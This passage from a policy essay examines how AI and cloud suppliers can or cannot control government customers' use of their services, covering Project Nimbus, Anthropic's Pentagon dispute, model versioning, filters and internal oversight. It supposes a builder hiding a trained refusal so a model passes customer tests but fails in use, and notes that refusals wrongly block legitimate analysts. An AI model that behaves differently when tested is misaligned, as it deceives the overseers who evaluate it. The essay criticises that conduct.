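Cloud companies faced this problem before AI builders did. When Microsoft checked *The Guardian*'s report on the Israeli unit against its own business records, it found evidence of how much storage Israel's defence ministry used in the Netherlands and of the ministry's use of AI services. The records supported the report, but Microsoft could hardly have learned from them alone that the stored files were phone calls. An AI builder that can count a customer's requests but not read them has much the same problem.

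Once Microsoft had the evidence, the company could act because its standard terms applied to the ministry. Google and Amazon may have given up that power. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. In October 2025, *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that leaked documents showed the contract barred both companies from suspending or restricting the service, even if Israel broke their terms of use. According to the documents, the companies would face financial penalties for doing so.

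Google has maintained that its terms of service apply to Nimbus. That doesn't necessarily contradict the leak, because a contract can include a rule but leave the supplier no way to enforce it. The full contract isn't public, so it is hard to know which clause would prevail. The Intercept reported in 2025 that Google had expected, before it signed, to see very little of what Israel did with the service.

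The two cases may be connected. *The Guardian*'s sources said that the unit Microsoft cut off planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon would then hold files that Microsoft had refused to store, under the Nimbus contract, which reportedly bars it from refusing. Any government that watched Microsoft withdraw its services has good reason to ask for similar terms. If it gets them, better monitoring won't help the supplier much, except perhaps in deciding whether to renew.

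### Control through new versions

A builder that can't change or switch off a delivered model can still shape the next one. Anthropic has no remote off switch for Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and a delivered model stays the same until Anthropic trains a complete replacement. The government and its cloud provider have to approve that replacement, according to a court declaration by Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy that AI News (2026) reported. The Pentagon and cloud companies first test the new model on prompts that resemble real work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

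When the appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion, it noted that the company still shapes each new version of its model. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios. In its California case, the government also said it feared "undisclosed guardrails" that carried out Anthropic's private moral views, according to Lawfare.

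Suppose Anthropic trained its next model to refuse to analyse large files of Americans' phone locations. If Anthropic announced this, the Pentagon could test what the model refused, then decide whether to take it, keep the old model or buy from somebody else. The refusal would give Anthropic some bargaining power, and how much would depend on how badly the Pentagon wanted the new model's other abilities.

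If Anthropic hid the refusal so that the model passed the tests and then failed in use, it would be doing what Michael's memo accused it of, and no customer who found out would trust it again. An honest builder can therefore use new versions to renegotiate, but not to enforce a restriction on a customer who is content with the old version. That version can remain useful for a long time, as the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude suggests.

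The refusals a builder trains into a model are also crude, as the Centers for Disease Control found with the commercial Claude. The model has only the information it is given, so it may refuse a legitimate analyst and help someone who has split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces.

If OpenAI's description of the Pentagon deal is accurate, it can react faster because it can change a filter without replacing the model. It could then interrupt the military's work during an operation, which Anthropic had no means of doing. The Pentagon nevertheless signed with OpenAI while calling Anthropic a risk, arguing in part that Anthropic might disable its model. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, the filters may block very little, or an unpublished clause may limit what OpenAI can do with them. The request for "minimal refusal rates" makes the last two explanations somewhat more likely.

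### Who else could look

Builders have caught misuse on their own services, as Anthropic did with the fake accounts. Elsewhere, the public has mostly relied on journalists, leaks and a freedom of information lawsuit to find out. These are slow and depend on luck, and they work worst on classified systems, where a source risks prison.

People inside the government could do some of this checking. Claude Gov already gives prompts a risk score that Anthropic isn't allowed to see. The Pentagon's inspector general, or congressional committee staff with the right clearances, could review scores like these and ask to read the prompts with the worst scores. This would avoid Michael's main objection, which was to giving a supplier any say over operations. But it would require officials willing to investigate their own department, and a law or contract that made the Pentagon keep the records.
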